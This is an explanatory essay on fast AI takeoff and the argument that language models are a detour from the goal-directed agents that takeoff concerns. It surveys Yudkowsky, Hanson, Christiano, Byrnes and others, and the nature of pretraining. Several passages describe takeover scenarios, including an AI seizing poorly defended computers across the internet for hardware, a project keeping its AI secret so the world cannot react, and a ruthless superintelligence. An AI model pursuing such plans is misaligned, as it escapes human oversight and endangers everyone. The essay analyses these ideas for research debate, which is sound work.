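# The argument that language models are a detour from the agents fast takeoff is about

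## Background: fast takeoff, language models and the argument in four premises

Fast takeoff is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence will go from roughly human-level ability, or less, to vastly superhuman ability within days, weeks or months, usually with a single project in the lead. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have instead developed through successive generations, released by a handful of companies, each somewhat better than the last. Many researchers count this as evidence against a fast takeoff. Some people who still expect a fast takeoff reply that language models are the wrong kind of system to look at, because they imitate human writing, while the hypothesis concerns agents that pursue goals and improve without human examples. On this "detour view", progress in language models provides little evidence about takeoff.

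### What fast takeoff meant

LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the web forum that hosted much of the debate, defines takeoff in general as the process by which an AI goes from some threshold, often "human-level", to being superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization. People disagree about how long that would take. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts the possibilities by duration, and the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives the cut-offs: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, minutes to days for a fast one. In practice the word is often looser than that, and a takeoff of several weeks or months usually counts as fast too. Bostrom models the speed as a fraction:

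rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. A takeoff is fast if optimization power rises sharply or recalcitrance drops sharply. An AI that works on its own design adds to optimization power, and adds more as it gets smarter.

The best-known picture of a fast takeoff comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, an early organisation for research on AI risk. He debated the subject with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in 2008 and again in person at a trading firm, in the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*. In the second debate he described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". A programming team much like the small AI projects of the day finds deep new insights, combines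 them with published work, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. This AI is a general learner rather than a store of knowledge. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that a well-designed mind needs so little data that a small pool of programmer-teachers is enough to start it off.

Self-improvement is the main driver of fast takeoff in this account. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares human researchers improving an AI to an investor who spends the interest on a bond, so that total returns grow in a straight line, y = mt. It compares an AI improving itself to an investor who reinvests the interest, so that growth is proportional to what is already there, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to fizzle out or to run away, since only an "exactly right" law of diminishing returns would keep it on a timescale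 comfortable for humans. The equation alone doesn't support that conclusion because, as a commenter under the post pointed out, m can take any value, and an exponential with a small m grows slowly.

So the case for speed rests on his reasons for expecting jumps. One is the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which he takes as slight evidence that general intelligence has a threshold. Another is that an AI improving itself slowly on a thousand processors might get more hardware by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet, or by renting it. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made the AI only ten times quicker at improving things, every later improvement would then run on the larger hardware base. The jump he was most willing to predict comes when the AI can do AI theory as well as human researchers.

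Hanson's *What Core Argument?* (2008) summed up the fast takeoff claim as an AI growing "within roughly a week" from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky disputed the figure. He thought it might take years to push an AI to the critical point, and wrote that his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. Both men evidently cared less about the number of days than about whether one project could get far ahead before anyone else reacted.

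Hanson thought this unlikely, because the pioneers of farming and of industry had gained only a modest lead. Other people copied them, and they needed a large economy around them. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for the gradual view. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year (quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021, a transcript of Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's essay). World output would then grow by about 19% a year for four years, far faster than anything in the historical record, before it grew by 100% in a single year. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse one would already transform the world.

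### Why language models looked like evidence against it

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could write a passable paragraph but tended to become incoherent soon after. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with much the same design and more than a hundred times as many adjustable parameters. It could translate, answer questions and write simple code when given a few examples. That year, researchers at OpenAI reported that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, called a power law, as developers add computing power, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by about the same fraction. By the release of GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI could forecast a large model's final error from training runs thousands of times smaller.

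The development of language models has hardly resembled the basement scenario. The leading models came from companies with enormous data centres, and competitors usually caught up with a new model within a year or so. Human engineers made the improvements, at least through the early generations. There was also warning, since hundreds of millions of people were using the systems long before anyone could call them superintelligent. Byrnes (2025) writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that most AI safety researchers now place the classic scenario between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". He still expects something close to it from a future kind of brain-like AI that is not a language model.

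People tend to conflate two different ways of resisting this evidence. One accepts that language models lead to superintelligence but denies that a smooth curve of prediction error implies a smooth effect on the world. Yudkowsky takes this position in the 2021 exchange. He argues that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical, and that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than a tenth of the human impact on the environment. This threshold reply doesn't depend on any claim about imitation.

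The detour view is instead that the curve measures the wrong kind of system. Yudkowsky hints at this too when he calls the generality of GPT-3 and of the game-playing program MuZero "weirdly shallow" and says researchers may still find something deeper. Someone could accept either reply and reject the other. Only the detour view depends on how language models acquire their abilities.

### How developers make a model, and how it comes to act

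A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers build it in stages.

The first and usually the longest stage is pretraining. The network processes a very large body of mostly human writing, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The error is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average error. The network learns a great deal of grammar and many facts this way because they help it predict, although nobody supplies them as rules or lists. At the end of pretraining it can continue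 almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well continue a question with more questions, as though it were completing an exam paper.

Post-training covers everything developers do to the weights after pretraining. They usually begin by fine-tuning the model on examples. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the data is a much smaller collection of requests paired with good responses, written by people and increasingly by other models.

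In reinforcement learning from human ratings, the model produces several responses to one request, and people mark which they prefer. A second network learns to predict those preferences, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses that this network scores highly. The model no longer copies a given answer, but human preferences still determine which answers count as good.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't even rely on human taste to judge the model's work. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its reasoning as it goes, and an automatic check determines which attempts succeeded. The check may be a known answer for a mathematics problem or a suite of tests for a program. Training strengthens whatever led to the successes. No human demonstrates the steps, and an attempt that no person would have written gets full reward if it passes. However,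 the model that makes the first attempts has already learned from human text. One of the main disputes over the detour view is how much of the final ability to credit to each stage of training.

The result is a system that takes in text and puts out text. (Many current models also handle images and sound, which changes little here.) To let the model act, developers add a scaffold, ordinary software that gives it tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program. The scaffold sends the model a description of the bug and a list of the commands it may use. The model replies with a command, such as one that runs the program's tests. The scaffold executes the command, adds the output to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out. For longer tasks, the model can keep notes in a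 file.

The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so whatever the system learns on the job is stored in the text or the notes. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), about a start-up that wants to change this, the researcher Khurram Javed mentions a partial exception. The code editor Cursor updates its autocomplete model from usage data, but it pools data from many users rather than training a separate copy for each.

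### The four premises

The detour argument depends on a contrast between imitation learning and goal-directed agency. A system learns by imitation when it learns to produce what a demonstrator would produce in the same situation. A goal-directed agent chooses actions because they lead to some outcome, and changes its actions when circumstances change. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and go, is a small-scale example of learning without demonstrators. It learned only from games against itself and came to play far better than any human. The argument runs as follows.

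1. Language models get their competence from imitating humans.
2. Competence of that origin does not extend far past human examples.
3. Fast takeoff is a claim about goal-directed agents whose competence does extend past human examples.
4. Turning a language model into such an agent needs a separate, hard ingredient.

Conclusion: the smooth progress of language models does not bear on whether takeoff will be fast.

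Premises 1 and 2 together imply a limit on how capable language models can become, but either premise could be false while the other is true. A model might owe much of its skill to reinforcement learning, which would make premise 1 false, and still never get far beyond what people can do. Or premise 1 might be true, and a system that has absorbed the writing of millions of specialists might still become more capable than any one of them.

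Premise 3 is a claim about what proponents of fast takeoff meant, so settling it requires checking what they wrote and when. If they had goal-directed agents in mind all along, the argument clarifies an old prediction. If they added that restriction after language models had done well, the argument looks more like an attempt to rescue the prediction.

Both adjectives in premise 4 are needed. A separate but easy ingredient would not help the argument, because developers would add it to their best language model, and any takeoff would then start from a system whose progress people had been charting for years. The thin-layer account directly opposes premise 4. It holds that pretraining supplies nearly all the competence an agent needs, and that a little further training or scaffolding supplies the rest.

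Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is somewhat too strong. Language models could affect a takeoff without taking off themselves, most obviously by speeding up the research that finds the missing ingredient. Byrnes grants that they will probably help somewhat with that research, but he classes them with earlier research aids such as Google. The safer conclusion is the one in the definition of the detour view, that progress in language models provides *little* evidence about takeoff. The argument removes a piece of evidence against fast takeoff but supplies none in favour, so anyone who accepts it still needs the older reasons to expect a fast takeoff, such as self-improvement or a threshold in general intelligence.

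### Two critics of language models who do not predict fast takeoff

Two of the most prominent critics of language models accept much of premises 1 and 2 but do not argue for a fast takeoff. One is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models are "about mimicking people, doing what people say you should do", and that building on them means "starting in the wrong place". Patel's headline for the interview summarized Sutton's view as being that language models "are a dead end". Sutton also rejected Patel's suggestion that imitation might give a model a useful starting point for learning from experience. He told Patel that researchers will eventually reach superintelligence, and in the 2026 podcast he called a mind that keeps on learning "within reach". But his objection to language models is about how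 minds learn, and he does not infer a sudden takeoff from it.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chair of his own start-up, supplied the other famous phrase when he said in The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024) that, on the path to human-level intelligence, a language model is "basically an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end". His timelines are not especially long, although he is usually presented as a sceptic who thinks advanced AI is far off. In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) he allowed that machines might match or surpass people in nearly all domains within the next decade, which falls inside the 5 to 25 years that Byrnes gives as a rough guess. He did also say at a lecture in April 2026 that human-level AI is "almost certainly much harder than we think", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach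 to AI* (2026). LeCun differs from the detour view in how he expects superintelligence to arrive. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024) that it is "not going to be an event", and he expects continuous progress, with each breakthrough spreading quickly to the rest of the field.

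## Who holds the view, and in which versions

The most developed statement of the detour view comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for something similar in 2021, but he distinguished shallow from deep thinking, while Byrnes distinguishes imitating people from pursuing goals. The two versions are easy to confuse, and evidence against one may not count against the other.

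### Byrnes: a small core, found late

Byrnes sets a high bar for general AI. His example in *Foom & Doom 1* is a system that writes a business plan, founds a company and brings it to a billion dollars of revenue a year without human help. Groups of people can do this. He argues that language models can do parts of it while people assign the tasks and hold the project together, and he expects that to stay true whatever developers add in post-training or scaffolds. He believes the models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", but writes that he won't defend this belief in the post. For most of the post, he supposes that language models never reach superintelligence and some other kind of AI does, and considers how that other kind would arrive.

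Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that the core exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and he thinks it more or less runs a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings. For readers who doubt this about the cortex, the brain as a whole can serve as the evidence instead. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates it from a chimpanzee's. Yet people with this brain invented farming, science and computers, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do, and none has produced a simulation of any practical use. Byrnes concludes that there is a very powerful learning algorithm nobody has discovered yet.

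This establishes less than he needs. The brain shows that such an algorithm is possible and that its blueprint is compact, but whether language models lack the same ability depends on facts about language models. A compact blueprint also doesn't guarantee quick engineering. A commenter on the post pointed out that language models have a simple core too, which a 30-page guide could convey, and that it still took many years of research to get from there to the current systems.

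Another obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes grants that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but lists some that could have come much earlier, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, had gone unproven for generations despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof might still turn out to be simple. A proof came in November 2026, with the use of AI. The long wait fits his point that money and fame don't guarantee an idea will be found early, but the use of AI fits less well with his view that language models are just a research aid like Google.

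The rest of the argument assumes the core claim and concerns how fast things would then move. Byrnes expects one design to cover every field. Economists tend to assume that people will have to do research and development to fit AI into each industry, and many believers in language models assume that AI will eventually do this work for them. Byrnes thinks the work won't be needed. A person can learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, using the same brain they use for everything else. If an AI learned in the same way, industry-by-industry development would no longer slow it down.

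He also guesses that a single gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a good home computer, could run a human-level AI at human speed and could even train one from scratch. He thinks training would take a thousandth of the computation developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, so this would mean about 2 × 10^22. The guess comes from his views about what the brain computes, and he defends it elsewhere. If he is right, researchers would not have to wait for investors or data centres. He imagines them training a system from random settings to adult human level in a couple of weeks, on perhaps ten data-centre chips. Tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford to do the same, and enough chips would already exist to run hundreds of millions of copies.

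His estimate of the remaining research is the most important figure for takeoff speed. He thinks superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of work away when the new approach first does anything impressive. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years needed to cross the same gap in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research.

Byrnes's reason is that a language model quickly reaches something like human competence by copying human text, but then has trouble getting past it. A system that doesn't imitate people has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess and go. Hardly anyone will notice such a system until it does something language models can't, because it has to compete with them for attention. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would keep it from superintelligence but not from using language or doing useful intellectual work.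 He therefore expects the hard part to be over by the time people notice, leaving only the work of making the system larger and faster and running many copies that cooperate.

This takeoff doesn't depend on self-improvement. In Bostrom's formula, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Recalcitrance is very low over the range in question, so intelligence rises steeply even if the research effort stays the same. Yudkowsky's older account put much more weight on an AI that does excellent AI research. Byrnes replies that the competence that made an AI so good at research would also make it good at everything else, so the critical change would already have happened. Self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short period.

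He estimates that the whole transition would take between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run goes from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent, perhaps within a week. The high end is longer than people usually mean by a fast takeoff, but it would still be abrupt for everyone who had been watching language models. He thinks a careful group with a big lead could deliberately slow things down, but by months at best.

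The 0-to-30 figure is the weakest part of this. The same commenter expects a cruder version of the new approach to come first, on a much bigger computer cluster. Developers would probably combine it with language models or train it partly on human examples, whether or not brains learn that way, because they would get useful results sooner. The first system to match top experts might use 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does over a lifetime, and improving the algorithm from there would take a while. That could be the slow step that Byrnes says he can't find. The commenter also doubts the AlphaZero comparison. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and go, and a go system would need roughly 30 to 300 times more computation to get from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play.

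A 300-fold increase in compute would seriously delay a company that is already filling its largest data centre, but it would be a small purchase for someone training on one gaming GPU. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the first working version would need a lot of compute. Most technologies start out inefficient, which favours the commenter, but Byrnes expects researchers to find the easy efficiency gains during the long period when nobody is paying attention.

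### The either-or version: replace language models or rebuild them

Byrnes put the argument differently in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He argues that random actions would practically never produce a new science, so something must explain how an AI that invents one finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. One is consequentialism, which here means choosing actions for their expected results through planning, search or reinforcement learning. The other is imitation of skilled people. He attributes the abilities of present language models almost entirely to imitation and only slightly to reinforcement learning.

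He concludes from this that one of two things will happen. Language models may continue to get their powers mainly from imitation, in which case they never get far past human-made data and a different kind of AI eventually reaches superintelligence. Or someone may get language models far past human data, but only by modifying them to draw on "the full powers of consequentialism", in which case they stop behaving like the models people know. He expects the first outcome, but says that which one happens "hardly matters in this context".

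He is discussing whether a superintelligence would be ruthless by default, and he has a point there. If current chatbots are fairly agreeable because they imitate mostly decent people, their behavior provides little reassurance about a system that doesn't work by imitation, however that system came about.

The choice matters a great deal for the speed of takeoff. If developers rebuild language models, the system that takes off will be developed from today's products. The same few companies would probably build it in the same data centres, and if they add the new ingredient gradually, measured progress in language models is progress towards that system. Language models may then lie on the road to superintelligence, so this version of the detour view keeps the claim about the system's character but not the one about speed. Takeoff could still be fast, for instance if the missing ingredient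 were found late and worked at once, but that would need a separate argument.

It is also unclear when a language model would count as rebuilt. Companies already train models with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and they do more of it every year. Byrnes doesn't say how much consequentialism a model needs before it has left the imitation branch, so a critic can fairly say that the rebuilding has begun and is gradual.

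Another commenter asked why a model couldn't learn to pursue goals by imitating people who pursue goals, including their social instincts. Byrnes replied by narrowing his claim. He grants that language models are not parrots and that their answers draw on deep and wide knowledge, which separates him from Yudkowsky, who called the models shallow. But he thinks they lack the open-ended learning that lets people, alone and together, keep building new knowledge on new knowledge over long periods. He illustrates this with models sealed in a box for thousands of years.

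### Yudkowsky: shallow and deep thinking

Yudkowsky set out his distinction in a series of online conversations in late 2021, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published as transcripts. In the first, he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed whether an AI could become very intelligent without pursuing goals in the world. Ngo offered GPT-3 as some evidence that it could, since the model handled a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 was an interaction between "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns". He suspected that "Stack More Layers", his name for enlarging the same kind of network, would not by itself produce a true general intelligence, because training had not found "sufficiently deep problem-solving patterns".

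He gave no exact definition of depth, and he told Ngo that he had had little luck explaining the underlying idea to anyone, but his examples give a reasonable sense of it. A system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, whether or not anybody wanted that, because both tasks rely on the same pattern. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains later proved able to build nuclear plants. A deep pattern, then, is one that many apparently unrelated tasks share, while a shallow pattern works for the examples it was learned from and others much like them. A computer can store vast numbers of shallow patterns, though, and so can look competent across a wide area.

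In a later conversation with Ngo on the subject, Yudkowsky said that AI had worked out "a subhumanly shallow kind of thinking" and could be expected to do more of it soon than the whole human species. Ngo asked him to imagine a future GPT that could hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky thought a model could do this without being able to do science, as long as it was reusing arguments it had read on the internet.

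Yudkowsky's view sounds a lot like Byrnes's, but the two differ over systems that learn without imitating people. MuZero learned its games without any human moves to imitate, yet Yudkowsky called it shallow along with GPT-3, though he added that it might develop along a different path. Byrnes uses MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, as his analogy for the kind of AI that will take off. Yudkowsky also told Ngo that "a shallow mind" might be able to prove the ABC conjecture, a very hard problem in number theory, with patterns learned through self-play and a very deep search. He wasn't sure this would work, but his picture of intelligence did not rule it out.

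So a shallow mind can come from learning without human examples as well as from imitation, and it can go beyond what people have done. By December 2026 AI had proved several famous open conjectures. Such proofs seem harder to explain for someone who says that imitation can't get far past human work than for Yudkowsky, who had already allowed for them. A language model that founded a new science would be much harder for him to explain.

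Ngo mainly objected to the distinction itself. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he argued that there is a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. To memorise more patterns, a system has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, and when the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of the world. He thought this fitted the success of deep learning better than Yudkowsky's account, but admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so his own view lost some credit for coming after the fact.

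Paul Christiano raised a different difficulty in his exchange with Yudkowsky. If some component greatly helped general problem-solving, he argued, people would also use it in ordinary machine learning, "since it's all the same stuff". The approach that leads to superintelligence would then attract heavy investment and improve in public long before it became dangerous. Byrnes has since told the podcast host Liron Shapira that the parts of a new kind of AI might not make language models any better, just as a heat shield is essential to a spacecraft but does nothing for an aeroplane. Both views are coherent, but Christiano's has the better record so far, since developers have found uses in language models for ideas from all over the field, including reinforcement learning.

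In 2021 Yudkowsky held part of the detour view. He thought that enlarging GPT-3 would not produce general intelligence, which needed something deeper. But he still found language models informative. GPT-3 was simpler than he had expected and generalised more widely, and he counted it as evidence for his side of an earlier debate with Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training for each domain. He also granted Ngo that it was some evidence for the rival view of Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, who had made something like an advance prediction of its success. And he told Christiano that the first truly general AI might come with enormous shallow abilities attached, so that it could master any field with enough data. In that case the techniques behind language models would supply part of the system that takes off.

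Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, moved further from the detour view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their central warning covers any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". The dangerous AI in their fictional scenario, Sable, is a successor to present-day reasoning models with a long-term memory. They also argue that training a model to succeed at hard tasks tends to make it pursue goals, which is close to the opposite of premise 4. None of this commits them to predicting that language models will reach superintelligence first, but their case no longer depends on language models being the wrong kind of system. Soares, who moderated the 2021 conversations, suggested at the time that the real disagreement was over how useful the shallow abilities would become "before dangerous things happen", which people can debate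 without assuming that language models are a detour.

### What Byrnes revised in 2026

By February 2026 coding agents had improved so much that Shapira, a software engineer, said he no longer really looked at his own code. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured time horizons of many hours, possibly as many as fourteen. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes about half the time. Shapira asked whether language models had got further than Byrnes thought they could.

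Byrnes made two concessions. He used to say that language models would "plateau", but withdrew the word because it implies that they stop improving in every respect. He pointed out that chess engines have not plateaued either, since they still get better at chess. He also said that he had never held a strong opinion about how far the models would get, but that if forced to guess in advance, "I suppose I would be surprised" by how powerful they had become.

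He still held that in some respects language models will never match a human brain. He said they struggle more the further a task is from anything people have written down or companies have paid experts to write. Everyday programming is close to a huge supply of existing code. New mathematical olympiad problems are also close to existing material, since a limited set of techniques can usually solve them. By contrast, he imagined spending a year on his own programming language, built on strange principles and never published. He guessed that he would still be better at using it than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He also warned against generalising from programming, because AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on specialised training data and focus much of that effort on code.

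Byrnes still forecast a fast takeoff, in which a new kind of AI would go from obscurity to "radical superintelligence" within a year or two, or less, and he still thought self-improvement was inessential. This is consistent, since his argument for speed doesn't depend on how good language models get. It also means that their progress can hardly ever count against that part of his view.

Replacing "plateau" with a claim about particular abilities is reasonable, but the new claim is harder to test. In June 2025 he wrote that people would find out "quite soon" whether language models could scale to superintelligence. In the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, a post from the summer of 2026, he said that language models can't do a certain kind of figuring things out, "not now and not ever", but that it was tricky to turn this into concrete predictions.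 He was confident that they could not wipe out humanity and also develop science centuries beyond the present and colonise the galaxy, but he only leaned towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity if their own survival afterwards didn't matter. A sceptic would want a prediction that could fail sooner, and the one about the private programming language is probably the best he has offered.

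The versions therefore rely on the four premises to different degrees:

| Version | 1. Competence comes from imitation | 2. It doesn't extend far past human examples | 3. Takeoff concerns agents that do go past them | 4. A separate, hard ingredient is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2025, and the replacement branch | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed; he doubts that language models can take it in at all |
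| Byrnes, rebuilding branch | Needed for today's models | Needed until the rebuilding | Needed | Separate, but not necessarily hard |
| Byrnes after the 2026 revision | Needed | Needed for some abilities only | Needed | Needed |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | Not needed; the patterns are shallow however the system learned them | Replaced by a limit on shallow patterns | Needed | Needed, though further training might find it |
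| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Not needed | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |

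## Whether predicting human text amounts to imitating humans

According to Premise 1, language models get their competence from imitating humans, but pretraining rewards prediction. People who equate the two tend to treat three claims as one: that the training signal consists of human behaviour to copy, that the process inside the model resembles human thought, and that the model's ability stops at about the human level. The first can be true without the other two. Someone could learn chess entirely from one grandmaster's games, think about positions quite differently from the grandmaster, and become the better player.

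### What the pretraining loss rewards

Pretraining minimises the average error over all the tokens in the training text. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, this average, called the loss, is

L = −(1/N) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to their book. A doctor's report describes a patient who became confused and began to shake on the third day in hospital, and then says that ammonia levels in the blood "were found to be". Suppose a language model predicting the next word gives 70% to "elevated", 20% to "normal" and 10% to everything else. The loss on that word is −log 0.2, or about 1.61, if it is "normal", and about 0.36 if it is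 "elevated".

Now suppose that many reports read exactly the same up to this point, and that 70% of them continue with "elevated", 20% with "normal" and 10% with some third word. A model that gives those probabilities has an average loss of about 0.80. A more confident model that gives 98% to "elevated" and 1% to each of the others averages about 1.40, because its loss is large whenever one of the other words comes next. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) notes that, in general, the expected loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the one that the text came from. If a model reached that minimum, its output would be statistically indistinguishable from the original text, and in this sense the training signal rewards imitation.

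But real reports differ in their earlier lines, which mention medicines, old illnesses and other test results. A model that could work out from those lines that this patient's ammonia was normal might put 95% on "normal" and have a loss of 0.05. A convincing report could contain either word, so a model that can already write one still has to learn some medicine to lower its loss further.

The doctor didn't have to work out the result, because the laboratory had already sent it. The model has to predict it without that information, whereas an imitator is supposed to be in the same situation as the demonstrator. "Imitation" therefore poorly describes how the model learns to predict the result. The term fits much better when the words come from the writer's own thinking, as with the next step of an argument. The training text contains many examples of both kinds of prediction.

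### Yudkowsky's case that predicting is harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, builds a general argument on this gap. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and then asks whether the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it limits how hard the job can be.

Yudkowsky's first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A writer can easily produce the line "8633, 89, 97" by picking the primes first and multiplying them, but someone predicting the line from left to right has to factor 8633 to get the second number. He grants that GPT won't manage this for large primes, but the example shows that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. He makes the same point with hash functions, which turn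 a text into a code that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Anyone can write down a code followed by the text it came from, but a predictor that sees the code first would have to reverse the function.

He then gives more ordinary examples. The results section of a scientific paper records the outcome of an experiment, and a news story records the events of a particular day, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People also spend hours writing text that GPT-4 has to predict in no more than a couple of hundred steps of computation per word. Even having to predict human mistakes doesn't limit the predictor to human ability, just as an actress who knows a man well enough to reproduce his errors on stage is not as error-prone as he is.

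Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, which he calls a "naked mathematical truth". He adds that it would be surprising if systems that learned a different and harder task ended up thinking like humans.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), in the newsletter AGI Friday, borrows a version of the argument from Yudkowsky and Soares that I find clearer than the one about primes.

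Doctors who don't understand a new disease can still record that a patient farmed bats, had a cough and later developed a fever. To predict the fever reliably from the earlier lines of the record, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had.

Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of fast takeoff, and his argument counts against premise 1. It also removes the easiest way to get from premise 1 to premise 2, since training on text humans wrote doesn't mean that the rewards for improvement stop at the human level. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* is about what the task rewards, and doesn't retract his earlier view that GPT-3 was shallow. He says in it that GPT-4 is still less smart than a human in many ways. The argument has also persuaded some people who hold the detour view. One reader who reviewed the post for the forum's annual vote expected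 language models to be a dead end, but still called the argument valid.

### What the task demands and what training finds

Language models were better than people at predicting the next token long before they were better at much else. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters beat every participant, and the seven people who spent about five hours on the task did no better than the rest. The gap was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words. This may be because people were unused to the odd way models split up text, but selecting those tokens may also have biased the comparison. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024)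 adds that the models may have done better because of their stored general knowledge, and could still be poor at planning.

Performance on the training task is therefore not limited to human level, but a system can be superhuman at the task and still be unimpressive. Several critics of Yudkowsky's post made this objection in the comments. Paul Christiano imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program that wins a third of its games has done no better than chance. When a system is far from perfect at a task, we can infer little about its abilities from how hard the task is to do perfectly.

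The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that human brains also have a prediction task with no upper limit, because they try to predict what the senses will deliver. That task includes even the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson, which a friend of his had helped analyse. People would also love to predict lottery numbers, but nobody can infer their abilities from that. In his view, the important question is how a learner with limited computing power can reduce its errors most efficiently. The most efficient way to predict a person's systematic mistakes may be to run something like the process that produced them, which brings the model closer to imitation again.

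Both critics accept that the task isn't limited to human-level intelligence, but they deny that this shows what training will find. Experiments by Finzi and colleagues help with that question. In one, a simple program updated a row of 32 black or white cells four times by a fixed rule. A language model was given the starting row with some cells hidden and had to predict the final row. The program only ran forwards, while the model had to account for what the hidden cells might have been. It learned to do so, but the computation this took grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the model were trying every combination. Ten hidden cells allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million.

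In another experiment, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols from a random table of probabilities, and the model was given only part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing part from the sequence as it went along, and its loss reached the theoretical optimum. The program contained no such method, because it had the whole table.

Yudkowsky is therefore right that a predictor can learn to do things that the source of its data never did. Whether it does depends on whether it can work backwards from what it sees with the computation it has. Large primes and hash codes resemble the case with many hidden cells, so they establish the principle but are a poor guide to what real models learn. Medical case notes are probably more like the table.

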